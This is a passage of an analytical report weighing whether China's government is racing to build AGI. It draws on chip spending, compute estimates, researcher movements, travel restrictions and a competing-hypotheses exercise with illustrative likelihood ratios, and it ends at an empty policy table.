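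The largest omission from company filings is unlisted companies. ByteDance, one of China's biggest buyers of AI chips, does not have to publish accounts like Tencent's, and neither does DeepSeek. The AI Futures Project cited public reports that Chinese companies together were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. That difference is much smaller than the eighteenfold one between the four American companies and the two Chinese ones, although the two comparisons do not measure quite the same thing. Anyone who relied only on figures from Alibaba and Tencent would probably greatly understate China's effort.

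### How to read a prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to publish a prospectus describing its owners, finances and risks. Zhipu and MiniMax both did so in Hong Kong, which makes them easier to study than DeepSeek. An invented example shows what an analyst can learn. Suppose a laboratory reports the following for one year:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 400 million yuan |
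| Research spending | 2 billion yuan |
| Computing costs within research | 1.5 billion yuan |
| Government grants | 60 million yuan |
| Shares held by state funds | 15 per cent |

The laboratory spends five times its revenue on research, so investors are paying for most of it. Three-quarters of the research money goes on computing, which suggests that the laboratory is training large models and not only adapting other companies' models for customers. The grants cover 3 per cent of research spending, so the laboratory could carry on almost as before if they stopped.

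The 15 per cent stake is harder to interpret, because a state fund might be a passive investor or might have the right to appoint directors and veto a sale. The section on shareholders' special rights therefore matters more than the percentage. A condition that the laboratory must pursue a particular research goal, or must put the state's orders before paying customers, would be real evidence of a state-led project. This question applies to Zhipu, in which several state-led funds invested in March 2025, according to ChinaTalk.

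Some support would not appear as a grant. A city could let the laboratory use a public data centre at half price, which would make its computing costs look low. A state-owned company could overpay for the laboratory's software, and the payment would count as revenue. The laboratory's list of its largest customers and suppliers can help reveal both kinds of support, though companies often describe them without naming them.

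As of early 2025, investment in Chinese laboratories did not look like a national concentration of resources. Zhipu had received $341 million from Alibaba and Tencent, and Moonshot $1 billion from Alibaba, while Microsoft had put about $14 billion into OpenAI. DeepSeek's 2026 fundraising, which included a state fund, was a step towards concentration, although much of the money came from its founder.

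### Fund registrations and procurement notices

When a Chinese state fund registers, the record lists its shareholders and the capital they have promised, which they may pay in over several years. Later registrations show which companies the fund has bought into, so an analyst could use them to check whether the state was backing two or three laboratories or a hundred AI companies of every kind. The registry would not show what officials told those companies to do.

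Procurement notices, in which public bodies invite bids and announce the winners, are more specific. They can give the number of chips, the price, the delivery date and the intended use. A public institute's order of 50,000 chips for one training cluster would be much stronger evidence of a race than a hospital's order of a chatbot.

The military examples so far involve adopting existing models rather than building AGI. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the Chinese army was already buying DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support cyberattacks. The most sensitive orders would not appear in public notices, so finding no military AGI project in those notices is only weak evidence that none exists.

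### How much computing power China has

Money is only a proxy for usable computing power, which is what analysts want to measure. The estimates agree that the United States has far more computing power, but they disagree about how much more.

| Source | What it describes | American compute for each unit of Chinese compute |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Share of advanced AI chips, 2024 | 5 |
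| RAND | Total compute, 2025 | About 10 |
| Study cited by Anthropic | Access to compute if the US tightens controls | About 11 |
| Rhodium Group | 2027, if Chinese firms can rent from American cloud companies | 7 |
| Rhodium Group | 2027, under strict controls | 12 |

The estimates differ because they cover different years and use different counting methods. Some count the chips in a country, while Rhodium counts the computing power Chinese firms can use, wherever the chips are. The first two rows therefore don't prove that the American lead doubled in a year.

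China makes a small share of the world's AI chips. In the analysis Anthropic cited, Huawei's output falls from 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 per cent in 2027. The percentage would halve if Huawei's output stayed the same and Nvidia's doubled, so the fall does not mean that Huawei will make fewer chips. The figures also leave out other Chinese designers, such as T-Head, and the Nvidia chips already in China. Because Anthropic wants tighter export controls, it has an interest in figures that make China look dependent on American chips.

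Huawei's use of materials supports the same conclusion. The AI Futures Project notes that one of Huawei's large AI systems needs about twice as much silicon and memory as Nvidia's equivalent for the same performance. When China's factories are short of both, they can make fewer chips if each one needs twice the material.

T-Head may change this somewhat. Wu expects T-Head's production to grow quickly in 2027 or 2028, and says it will probably supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027. Alibaba has a reason to forecast strong growth because it plans to list T-Head on the stock market, but it says it is already training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips.

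### What the figures miss

Smuggling adds computing power that official sales figures omit. Nanos and colleagues estimated that restricted Nvidia chips in China could draw more than 1.5 gigawatts. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, that is 750,000 to 1 million chips. Some of the money spent on these chips may still appear in company accounts as server purchases or payments to data-centre operators, with no sign that the chips were banned.

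Renting chips abroad causes the opposite problem for anyone who looks only at capital spending. A company that buys a chip records capital spending, but one that rents a chip in Malaysia by the month normally records an operating cost. If two companies trained the same model, the one that rented its chips would seem to have invested nothing. Lau said in November 2026 that the new American rule had reduced the advanced computing power available to Chinese companies, whether they rented it overseas or built it themselves. This gap in the figures may therefore now shrink.

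The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that American controls made computing power about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies. If Alibaba and Tencent had spent all of their $20 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on computing power at that price, they would have got what an American company could buy for about $12 billion. The American companies spent 11 times as much, which would have bought them about 17 times as much computing power. Cheaper electricity in China would offset a little of this difference, but chips are the scarcer input.

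Secret spending is the most difficult possibility to rule out, because China could hide the cost of an AGI project in its military or intelligence budgets. The chips would be harder to hide, because 100,000 of them would need 150 to 200 megawatts of power and would leave fewer for everyone else. A small secret research programme could easily escape notice, but it would not concentrate national resources in the way the race claim describes.

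### A shortage of chips or a lack of intent?

ChinaTalk's Believer made the main objection to using any of these figures as evidence about intentions. If Chinese companies are not building clusters of 100,000 chips, it may be because they can't get the chips. On this view, export controls cause the low spending that sceptics cite as proof that China is not racing.

Tencent's accounts support the objection. The company's capital spending fell 24 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, and it said full-year spending would be lower than planned. Quartr's *Tencent (700) Q3 2025 earnings summary* attributes this to the availability of AI chips, not a change in strategy. Tencent made a profit of 230 billion yuan that year, so it could have afforded to spend much more. A year later, its quarterly spending was more than six times as high. It would have been wrong to conclude from the 2025 figures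 that Tencent did not care much about AI.

But wanting more chips is different from racing to AGI. According to Wallstreetcn's *Tencent conference call* (2025), executives also said that the company's chip reserves were sufficient for the time being. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* reports that the supply of chips was limiting its cloud business in mainland China at the same time. Tencent most likely had enough chips for its own products but not enough for all its customers. It wanted more computing power to sell, which is a good commercial reason to spend 81 billion yuan once it could.

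How the chips already in China are grouped is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how many more the country could buy. ChinaTalk's Skeptic cited an estimate that China added more than 1 million AI chips in 2024, enough in principle for several clusters of 100,000. But the chips were spread across many small clusters, and many were idle much of the time. A government determined to reach AGI first could have combined some of them into larger clusters.

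A calculation with invented numbers shows why scattered and idle chips are stronger evidence than low spending. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing is racing to AGI. Low spending is likely either way, say 80 per cent likely if Beijing is racing without enough chips and 90 per cent if it isn't racing, so seeing it should lower the analyst's estimate only to about 28 per cent. Scattered and idle chips might be 20 per cent likely if Beijing is racing and 70 per cent likely if it isn't, so seeing those instead should lower the estimate to about 11 per cent.

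Chips can be scattered for reasons other than the lack of a race, so the figure for a race should not be zero. Chips from different makers are hard to combine, smugglers deliver in small batches, and local governments built data centres to attract business. The Skeptic's evidence is from early 2025. Alibaba now sells software that manages clusters of mixed chips, so combining them may have become easier. To apply the test today, analysts would need a new count of the largest clusters, as well as data on how busy they are and how much of their time is spent on training.

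Beijing's restrictions on buying Nvidia chips are further evidence against a sprint to AGI. They are the clearest case of the state overriding what companies wanted, and they immediately left Chinese laboratories with less computing power. A government would be unlikely to do this if it expected AGI within two years, but it might if it expected AGI in 15 years, because its own chip industry would matter more by then than any single model.

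The American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres provides another test, because companies short of computing power must choose how to use it. Tencent said the next version of its main model would take longer to train, but that Chinese chips could handle inference, which means running finished models for users. If the state had made AGI its first priority, one might expect it to take chips from WeChat's assistant and give them to the researchers. The test is imperfect, because chips good enough for inference may be poor at training. Alibaba plans to reserve T-Head's best chips for developing its own models and for a few close partners, and to buy a wider mix of chips for inference. That plan puts research first, but the company appears to have chosen it without direction from the state.

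Alibaba also said after the rule that it might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032, and that its capital spending could fall somewhat, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. If spending does fall, a shortage of chips will again be at least part of the reason. The Chinese government's response to the shortage would be more revealing. It could leave companies to compete for the remaining chips or decide who gets them.

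The very large clusters that officials are to study under the 2026 five-year plan could provide the best evidence. If the government builds one, the important facts will be who may use it and on what terms. Renting time to hundreds of companies would serve the AI+ initiative, while reserving the cluster for a single laboratory's training runs, free of charge and for months at a time, would look much more like a race to AGI.

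## Testing the belief with hiring and the movement of researchers

A state racing to AGI would need people as well as chips, and few researchers know how to train a frontier model. It would probably move many of them into a few state or secret laboratories, limit their travel, stop them publishing and pay others to come home. A halt in publishing can reveal a secret program. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. China has begun to limit researchers' travel and offers researchers money to return, but in 2026 its leading AI researchers were still publishing and still working for competing companies.

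### Where top researchers study and work

Many of the figures quoted about AI talent come from one method. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, took authors of papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and looked up where they had studied and where they worked. It treated the country of a researcher's first degree as their country of origin. The first edition covered 675 authors from 2019, and MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the exercise for 2022. The Economist then applied the method to 600 random papers from 2025, which had almost 4,000 authors. The workplace figures below for the two earlier years are from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

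| Per cent of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29 | 47 | About 50 |
| Working in China | 11 | 28 | 37 |
| Working in the United States | 59 | 42 | 32 |
| Chinese graduates who stayed in China | About 33 | 58 | 68 |

The growth in Chinese-educated AI researchers is good evidence of capability, but it began too early and is part of too broad a trend to be a sign of a race to AGI. According to MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem*, the number of NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree had already risen from about 100 in 2009 to nearly 1,000 in 2018. Other sciences saw a similar rise. Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* reports that the share of papers in elite journals with an author based in China rose from about 4 per cent in 2003 to 27 per cent in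 2022, and approached half in chemistry.

The number of Chinese researchers working abroad can rise even as the share who stay in China grows, so the last row of the table doesn't show that fewer are leaving. Suppose a country produces 100 top researchers, and 33 stay. Some years later it produces 300, and 200 stay. The share staying has doubled to two-thirds, but the number working abroad has risen from 67 to 100.

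In AI, too, China has probably kept a larger share of its researchers while the number working in other countries also grew. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,290 in 2025, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. If the number of authors grew in proportion, about three times as many Chinese graduates were working outside China in 2025 as in 2019, and the number at American institutions had more than doubled.

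Conference papers also misrepresent who is doing the work. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need them for promotion, while many of America's best researchers work in laboratories that publish little. About 35 per cent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree, but only 15 per cent of the 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, a list that includes marketing and design staff, had any Chinese degree. Conference data would also miss researchers at a secret Chinese laboratory.

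An affiliation also doesn't reveal a person's nationality. MacroPolo's method counts a Korean who studied at Tsinghua University as Chinese, and a Chinese citizen who went to college in Ohio as American. The study that Stanford SCCEI summarises uses names to estimate ethnicity and treats a move from a foreign institution to a Chinese one as a return, so a Californian of Chinese descent who took a first job in Beijing would count as a returnee.

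### Who went back

Following the same people over time avoids some of these problems. Sheehan and Zhuang took the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had earned their first degrees in China and worked at American institutions, and looked them up again in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. The sample is small, but a national campaign to bring home the best people in the field had clearly not drawn most of this group away from American institutions.

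The ten who left were unusually influential. Two, including Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, founded start-ups, two took senior jobs at large technology companies, and five became professors. None of those nine destinations looks like a closed national project, though people who joined such a project might be hard to trace.

The Economist found that the share of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees who were back in China rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025. This is compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's result because the newer sample includes recent graduates and people who studied outside the United States, whereas many of the 87 who stayed had already settled into American careers.

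State programmes explain only part of the movement. One of them, the Qiming Plan, offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. But returning researchers told The Economist that they were also drawn by good jobs, interesting work and being near their families. Visa problems and suspicion in America pushed others away. China has also created a visa to attract foreign scientists, but so far it has had little success in AI. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one person had made the opposite journey.

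### DeepSeek's authors

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up the 223 names on DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. An OpenAlex profile gives a rough career history by listing the institutions an author has named on past papers. They found affiliations for 201 people. Of these, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions, and 49 had at some point been at an American one, 31 of them for just a year.

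In June 2026 the same researchers published an update for the Hoover Institution that covered seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole careers in China, almost the same share as before. Of those who had moved between countries, 70 per cent had ended up in China.

The DeepSeek study concludes that American institutions are training researchers who then leave, but it can't show this because it includes only people who worked for a Chinese company. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers train in America, 900 stay, and 20 of the 100 who go home join DeepSeek. Nearly all of DeepSeek's American-trained staff will then be back in China, even though 90% of the researchers stayed in America. Sheehan and Zhuang's design is much better for measuring how many people leave.

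Shared names are another problem. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, tested OpenAlex on 900 Chinese scholars. They found that 87 had more than one identity in the catalogue, 72 had none, and some records combined several people with the same name. Papers by "Zhang, Zhiguo" listed three unrelated sets of institutions.

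Zegart and Johnston's list of DeepSeek's American connections includes Pfizer, a fuel-cell company and Boston Children's Hospital. It also shows the founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States, which does not match published accounts of his career. Some of these entries probably belong to other people. Such mix-ups add foreign jobs and citations to a person's record, making DeepSeek's staff look more international and experienced than they are. OpenAlex can also understate foreign experience, because it does not record the time someone spent earning an American master's degree if they published nothing there.

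OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* advises analysts to check each match against the affiliation printed on the paper. Until someone does that for DeepSeek, the data on individual careers and the citation averages are not reliable, though the finding that a large part of its staff trained entirely in China is fairly reliable.

The author lists also allow a version of Flyorov's test. In 2025, 31 people were listed on all five papers. A year later, 31 were listed on all seven. Anyone on all seven was also on the first five, so if both counts followed the same rules, these are the same 31 people, and none had disappeared from DeepSeek's papers by April 2026. The company may still credit people who have left, but moving a whole team to a secret project would probably have been noticeable in the lists.

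The study is weaker evidence of who directs the work. It links 53 of the authors to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body with 153 affiliated institutions in the catalogue. Much Chinese science happens in state institutions, so these links mostly show where people studied or once worked.

### Limits on travel

The Chinese government has restricted the movement of AI staff in stages, though most of the details come from anonymous sources. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to a summary of the report in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), officials feared that travellers would reveal secrets or that the United States would detain them as bargaining chips. In 2018 Canada had arrested Huawei's Meng Wanzhou at the request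 of the United States. GZERO Media (2025) noted that the instructions were warnings, not an official ban.

Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that by May 2026 government agencies had begun requiring approval for foreign trips by people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Many outlets repeated the story, but they added no support for it because they all relied on Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Ghosh's *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) said that Reuters could not immediately verify the story.

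In September Bloomberg reported that the limits now covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. Citing the same report, the Taiwanese news site Newtalk added that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether the rule applied to every restricted person's family.

The strongest evidence is a published regulation that took effect on 15 September. According to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), it allows exit bans on citizens who endanger "industrial or technological security", including by breaking the rules on technology exports. The regulation applies to everyone, so it confirms that the state has the legal power Bloomberg described but does not show how the state treats AI researchers.

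### A race, trade secrets or political control

A government racing to AGI would want to keep its best researchers at home, but so would one protecting its companies' secrets or extending its control over private business. The existence of travel limits is therefore weak evidence for any one of these motives, and the limits' timing and scope are more useful.

The race interpretation fits Bloomberg's account of leading engineers as strategic assets, but it fits less well with what those engineers were allowed to publish. DeepSeek released its V4 model and a paper about it in April 2026, months after the travel restrictions had reportedly begun. A government that believed a few researchers were about to win a decisive contest would have had more reason to block that paper than to restrict their holiday travel.

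Protection of technology explains more of the details of the restrictions, which cover chip executives as well as AI staff. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Bloomberg linked the officials' worries to Meta's $2 billion purchase of the Chinese AI company Manus, which Beijing later ordered Meta to undo. China's draft export controls also fit this explanation, because they exempt technology that is already public. A published paper leaves out failed experiments and much of the practical skill of training a model, and a researcher who joins an American company brings that knowledge with them. Nusca (2026) interprets the measures the same way in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*.

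A general wish for political control helps explain China's methods, but not why officials turned to AI and chip companies in particular. China has long required executives of state companies and scientists in sensitive fields to get permission to travel, and has now extended the practice to private firms. The September regulation is vague enough to reach far beyond technology. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that only actual cases would show how broadly China applies it.

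Beijing is most likely protecting valuable technology with controls it had already used elsewhere. A government in an AI race might do this, but one that wanted AI only for its factories would also object to losing its best engineers to Meta. The policy may backfire. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious researchers might now leave early in their careers, before the restrictions apply to them. If so, the share of Chinese graduates who stay in China should fall in later NeurIPS samples.

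### What job advertisements could add

Job advertisements can show what a laboratory plans to work on before it publishes anything. The duties they describe are more informative than the slogans. Liang has already said that DeepSeek exists to build AGI, so an advertisement that repeats this adds almost no information. Vacancies in continual learning, which he considers the main unsolved problem, would show that the company was spending money on that goal. Vacancies for researchers to test whether its models could escape control would be more surprising, since he did not raise such dangers with investors.

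At ByteDance, the balance between research and product vacancies could partly make up for the lack of published accounts of its strategy. At Alibaba, the useful comparison is between jobs developing new models and jobs helping cloud customers use existing ones. BIGAI, a state laboratory, has "general intelligence" in its name, so the term would mean little in its job advertisements. Security vetting, a ban on publishing or a sudden search for engineers to run a very large training cluster would be stronger signs of a national project.

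Counting words in job advertisements would mislead, partly because 通用人工智能 is as ambiguous there as in official plans. The word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security, so a search for it would mix research on controlling AI with ordinary cybersecurity and the chatbot checks that regulators require.

Standard text in job advertisements causes even larger errors. If a company ended all 400 of its advertisements with a sentence about the road to AGI, a keyword search would classify every job as AGI work. After removing 100 duplicates and reading the duties, an analyst might find 30 research jobs, 6 safety jobs and 264 in sales, products and administration. Only a tenth of the vacancies would be for research, and some of those might have nothing to do with AGI.

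A fair count of vacancies would start with a list of employers and dates chosen in advance. The analyst would save every vacancy on each company's own website on those dates and remove duplicates. Two people should then separately sort the rest by duties, without seeing the employer's name. The count should treat American laboratories the same way for comparison. Even then, one advertisement may lead to 50 hires or none, and laboratories often approach famous researchers directly. A secret project would probably recruit by invitation, so its vacancies, like its papers, would be hard to find.

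Talent data can settle much of the argument about capability, because they show that China now trains and keeps enough good researchers to build leading models. They also provide some evidence about how the work is organised, since the researchers who can be traced mostly work at universities and competing companies. But they cannot establish the leadership's aims, because the same researchers could be in the same jobs whether the government hoped those companies would reach AGI first or only wanted better software for its factories.

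## Weighing the evidence together

Analysts can agree on most of the facts about Chinese AI and still disagree about China's AI strategy. Someone who starts from DeepSeek's ambitions and someone who starts from the AI+ initiative can each find many supporting facts, because many facts fit more than one account. Comparing the accounts shows which facts help to choose between them.

### Four accounts of Chinese strategy

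The evidence on policy, money, chips and researchers leaves four main hypotheses:

- State race: the government has made reaching AGI first a national goal and is concentrating resources on it. This is the race claim.
- Company race: companies pursue AGI with their investors' money, and the government lets them without adopting their goal.
- Adoption first: the government's priority is to spread AI through the economy, and it values frontier models mainly as tools for doing so.
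- Dual strategy: the government pursues AGI and adoption together and gives neither priority.

Jacob Helberg described a state race in a 2024 statement to Reuters. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) supports a company race, reporting that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The same essay gives the impression that Chinese AI companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Brookings comes close to the adoption-first view, as does *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), which describes officials as focused on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer. The Jamestown Foundation argues for a dual strategy whose two parts it calls "inseparable".

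### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence services have a standard procedure for problems like this. Richards Heuer, the CIA analyst who warned against mirror-imaging, described it in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book. The analyst lists the hypotheses and the evidence, records in a matrix how well each item of evidence fits each hypothesis, and discards items that fit all of them equally well. The analyst then tries to reject hypotheses, checks how far the conclusion depends on a few items, and reports how likely each hypothesis is. Finally, the analyst writes down which future events would change the judgment.

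Heuer compares evidence that fits every hypothesis to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness they have. China's spending on chips is evidence of this kind, because all four hypotheses predict it. In the matrix below, a plus means an item fits the hypothesis, a minus means it counts against the hypothesis, and a zero means it does neither. The marks are illustrative, and another analyst might change several of them.

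| Evidence | State race | Company race | Adoption first | Dual strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No known cluster that the state has reserved for one laboratory | − | + | + | 0 |
| Founders name AGI as their goal | + | + | 0 | + |
| National targets measure adoption | − | 0 | + | + |
| The five-year plan arguably calls for research towards AGI | + | 0 | − | + |
| Officials limited purchases of Nvidia chips | − | − | − | − |

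Heuer's rule is to prefer the hypothesis with the fewest minuses, because almost any reasonable hypothesis can have a long list of pluses. The state race has three minuses, adoption first has two, and the company race and the dual strategy have one each. But the dual strategy has only one partly because it predicts so little. A government with two priorities could fund laboratories, subsidise factories or do both, so few discoveries would count against this hypothesis.

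The limits on Nvidia chips count against every hypothesis, since they slow laboratories and ordinary users alike. This suggests that the list is missing a possibility, which is that the government puts independence from foreign technology ahead of both AGI and adoption. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) gives "self-reliance" as one of the usual descriptions of China's path. This aim can also be combined with any of the four hypotheses, since a government could, for example, want AGI but only on Chinese chips.

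### How well the procedure works

The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, call this perhaps the best-known technique of its kind. Experiments have found little benefit from it. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates six invented graffiti cases and asked how likely it was that each suspect was a gang member or a street artist. People who used the technique gave no more coherent probabilities than people who worked in their own way. Those using the technique also treated evidence that favoured neither side as support for one of them.

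In an earlier experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, intelligence analysts who used the procedure gave less coherent and marginally less accurate probabilities than those who did not. Those who used it were better at rating the usefulness of evidence, but this did not improve their answers. One weakness is that the procedure has no step for considering how likely each hypothesis was to begin with. Dhami (2019) notes that its results depart from those of probability theory when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others.

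These experiments used short, invented cases. In a long inquiry into China, the matrix could still help by recording analysts' reasoning, so that those who disagree can find the row they rated differently. But they should not settle the question by counting minuses. Training in probability has a better record. According to *Developing expert political judgment*, less than an hour of it improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent in forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored over four years.

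### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio replaces the plus or minus with a number. The analyst estimates how probable an item of evidence would be if one hypothesis were true, then divides that by how probable it would be if another were true. A ratio of 1 means the item does not help choose between the two hypotheses. To combine several items, the analyst multiplies the starting odds by each ratio in turn.

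The following example compares the state race with adoption first. All of its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it in a state race | Chance if adoption comes first | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concentrated training cluster | 20% | 80% | 1/4 |
| Founders talk about AGI | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Official texts centre on adoption | 40% | 80% | 1/2 |

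From even odds, the result is 1 × 1/4 × 1.5 × 1/2, or about 0.19. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of about 16 per cent.

A secret race would make the missing cluster less surprising. If the chance of seeing no cluster in a state race is 40 per cent instead of 20, the first ratio becomes 1/2 and the result rises to about 27 per cent.

The payoffs determine whether the difference between a 16 and a 27 per cent chance of a race matters. When racing alone was worth 3 and restraint alone was worth 0, restraint was the better choice if the chance of a race was below one half, so both estimates lead to restraint. When restraint alone meant domination by the rival, the threshold fell to one fifth, which is between the two estimates, so a government's assumption about secrecy would decide whether it raced.

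Neither figure is the overall probability that China's government is racing, because the example leaves out two of the four hypotheses. If all four start out equally likely, and the company race and the dual strategy fit the evidence as well as adoption first does, the probability of a state race is about 6 per cent rather than 16. The result also depends on the starting odds, so someone who began at three to one in favour of a state race would end at 36 per cent after seeing the same three items.

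### How the calculation can go wrong

The multiplication works only if each item adds information that the others do not. Several outlets reported Liang Wenfeng's remarks to investors. An analyst who treated three of those reports as separate items, each with a ratio of 1.5, would raise the result from 16 to 30 per cent without learning anything new. Sceptics can make the same mistake with official texts. Counting the AI+ opinions, the five-year plan and the 2026 work report separately, at 1/2 each, would cut the result to about 4.5 per cent, although all three came from the same leadership within seven months.

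People find this error hard to avoid. When Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) gave people two clues that always went together, those using Heuer's procedure tended to rate the clues as if they were independent, and the tendency was stronger when the overlap was more obvious. A step-by-step version of the likelihood calculation did not solve the problem. An analyst can reduce the error by tracing every item to its origin and giving each origin only one likelihood ratio.

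Analysts can also reach a conclusion first and then look for evidence that supports it. A search of Chinese documents for 通用人工智能 will produce a long list of apparent AGI programmes, while a search for applications will produce an equally long list of factories and hospitals. Even with a fair list, analysts can easily adjust a ratio after seeing the total. A believer in the race claim and a sceptic could avoid this by agreeing in advance which records to check and how much each possible finding should count.

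Deception is harder to guard against. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, American intelligence agencies had reported no sign that a test was near. Heuer objected that analysts should have asked whether they could realistically expect to see preparations, since India had a motive to hide them. In a state race, China could easily hide a small research team but would struggle to hide a cluster of 100,000 chips. Misleading official texts would hamper the race itself, because provincial officials would follow them and spend their effort on adoption.

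Secrecy can at most make a missing cluster worthless as evidence against a race. With a likelihood ratio of 1 for the cluster, the probability of a race is 43 per cent, still below the example's starting point of 50 per cent. Missing research papers, however, can be evidence for a secret programme, as they were for Flyorov.

Old evidence can mislead even when it was accurate at the time. The claim that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips comes from ChinaTalk's debate of early 2025. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (September 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre it was building. DeepSeek intended to use the chips for inference and had no current plans to train models on them. The timing depended on how many chips Huawei could make.

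The 2025 claim may therefore soon be false, although no public evidence shows that the state has reserved a cluster of that size for one laboratory's training. An analyst should put a date beside each item and recheck it before using it.

### Signs to watch

Several developments in 2026 could look like signs of a state race, but each also has an innocent explanation. In June, China was drafting a five-year plan for a national network of AI data centres, according to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026). The plan would cost about $59 billion a year, or about 9 per cent of the $650 billion that Brookings says four American companies planned to spend in 2026. The draft called for 80 per cent domestic technology, which suggests that one aim was to replace foreign suppliers.

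In July, Chinese officials and engineers presented a project to join the country's computing resources into a single grid. Zhang (2026), in *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* in the state newspaper China Daily, describes it as a service for ordinary users that will take decades to build, though a state racing to develop AI would also need to pool its chips. The same month Deng (2026), in *China, long seen as the world’s factory*, reported that Beijing aimed to add 50,000 petaflops of AI computing power in the second half of the year. That is roughly the speed of 160,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, if the figure refers to 16-bit operations. The stated purpose was a "token economy", a business of running models for customers. Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write.

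The most surprising sign came in mid-November, when the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose aims conflict with what people want, and that humanity might not survive it. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan thinks no Chinese publication of such standing had put the danger so strongly before, though the article may express only the journal's own view. ChinaTalk's Believer had argued in 2025 that only people who believe in very powerful AI fear such risks. That is reasonable, but leaders with that belief might want to limit such AI instead of racing to build it. The article is therefore better evidence that some people in the party take AGI seriously than that the government is racing.

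The next table lists signs that would be more informative. The dates are deadlines for checking, not forecasts. The last column gives an innocent explanation for each sign that should raise belief in a state race, and shows how a race could still be under way despite each sign that should lower it.

| Check by | Sign | Belief in a state race | Where to look | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
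| March 2027 | The government work report sets a deadline or budget for AGI | Up | The published report | The phrase means general-purpose AI |
| September 2027 | Cloud companies lose chips to a laboratory that the state favours | Up | Half-year results of Alibaba and Tencent | American controls have cut supply, and the laboratory paid more |
| December 2027 | The state reserves 100,000 chips for one laboratory's training runs | Up | Procurement notices, power connections, satellite images | Several laboratories will take turns |
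| December 2027 | Regular authors at several laboratories stop publishing at once | Up | Author lists on papers | Companies are protecting trade secrets |
| December 2027 | The national computing grid sells time to many users on equal terms | Down | Prices and user numbers | A separate, secret cluster does the training |
| December 2027 | Beijing judges provinces by the 70 per cent adoption target | Down | Progress reports on AI+ | The race is a separate programme |
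| December 2028 | China lets inspectors check large training runs | Down | The text of an agreement, inspectors' reports | Beijing hopes to slow America down and cheat |

Finding a reserved cluster would change the result most. Suppose an analyst thinks such a cluster is ten times as likely in a state race as under an adoption-first strategy. Finding one would replace the ratio of 1/4, assigned because no cluster had been found, with a ratio of 10. The probability of a state race would then rise from 16 to 88 per cent.

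If Beijing set a numerical target for model capability, that would be some evidence that it is pursuing the dual strategy rather than adoption first. A government interested mainly in adoption would have good reason to set targets for computing power and use, but much less reason to set one for capability. In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation predicted that Beijing would soon set more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the use of AI agents.

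### Policies under all four hypotheses

Governments have to choose policies before they know which of the four hypotheses is right. Some policies make sense under all four, while others depend heavily on one.

| Policy | State race | Company race | Adoption first | Dual strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
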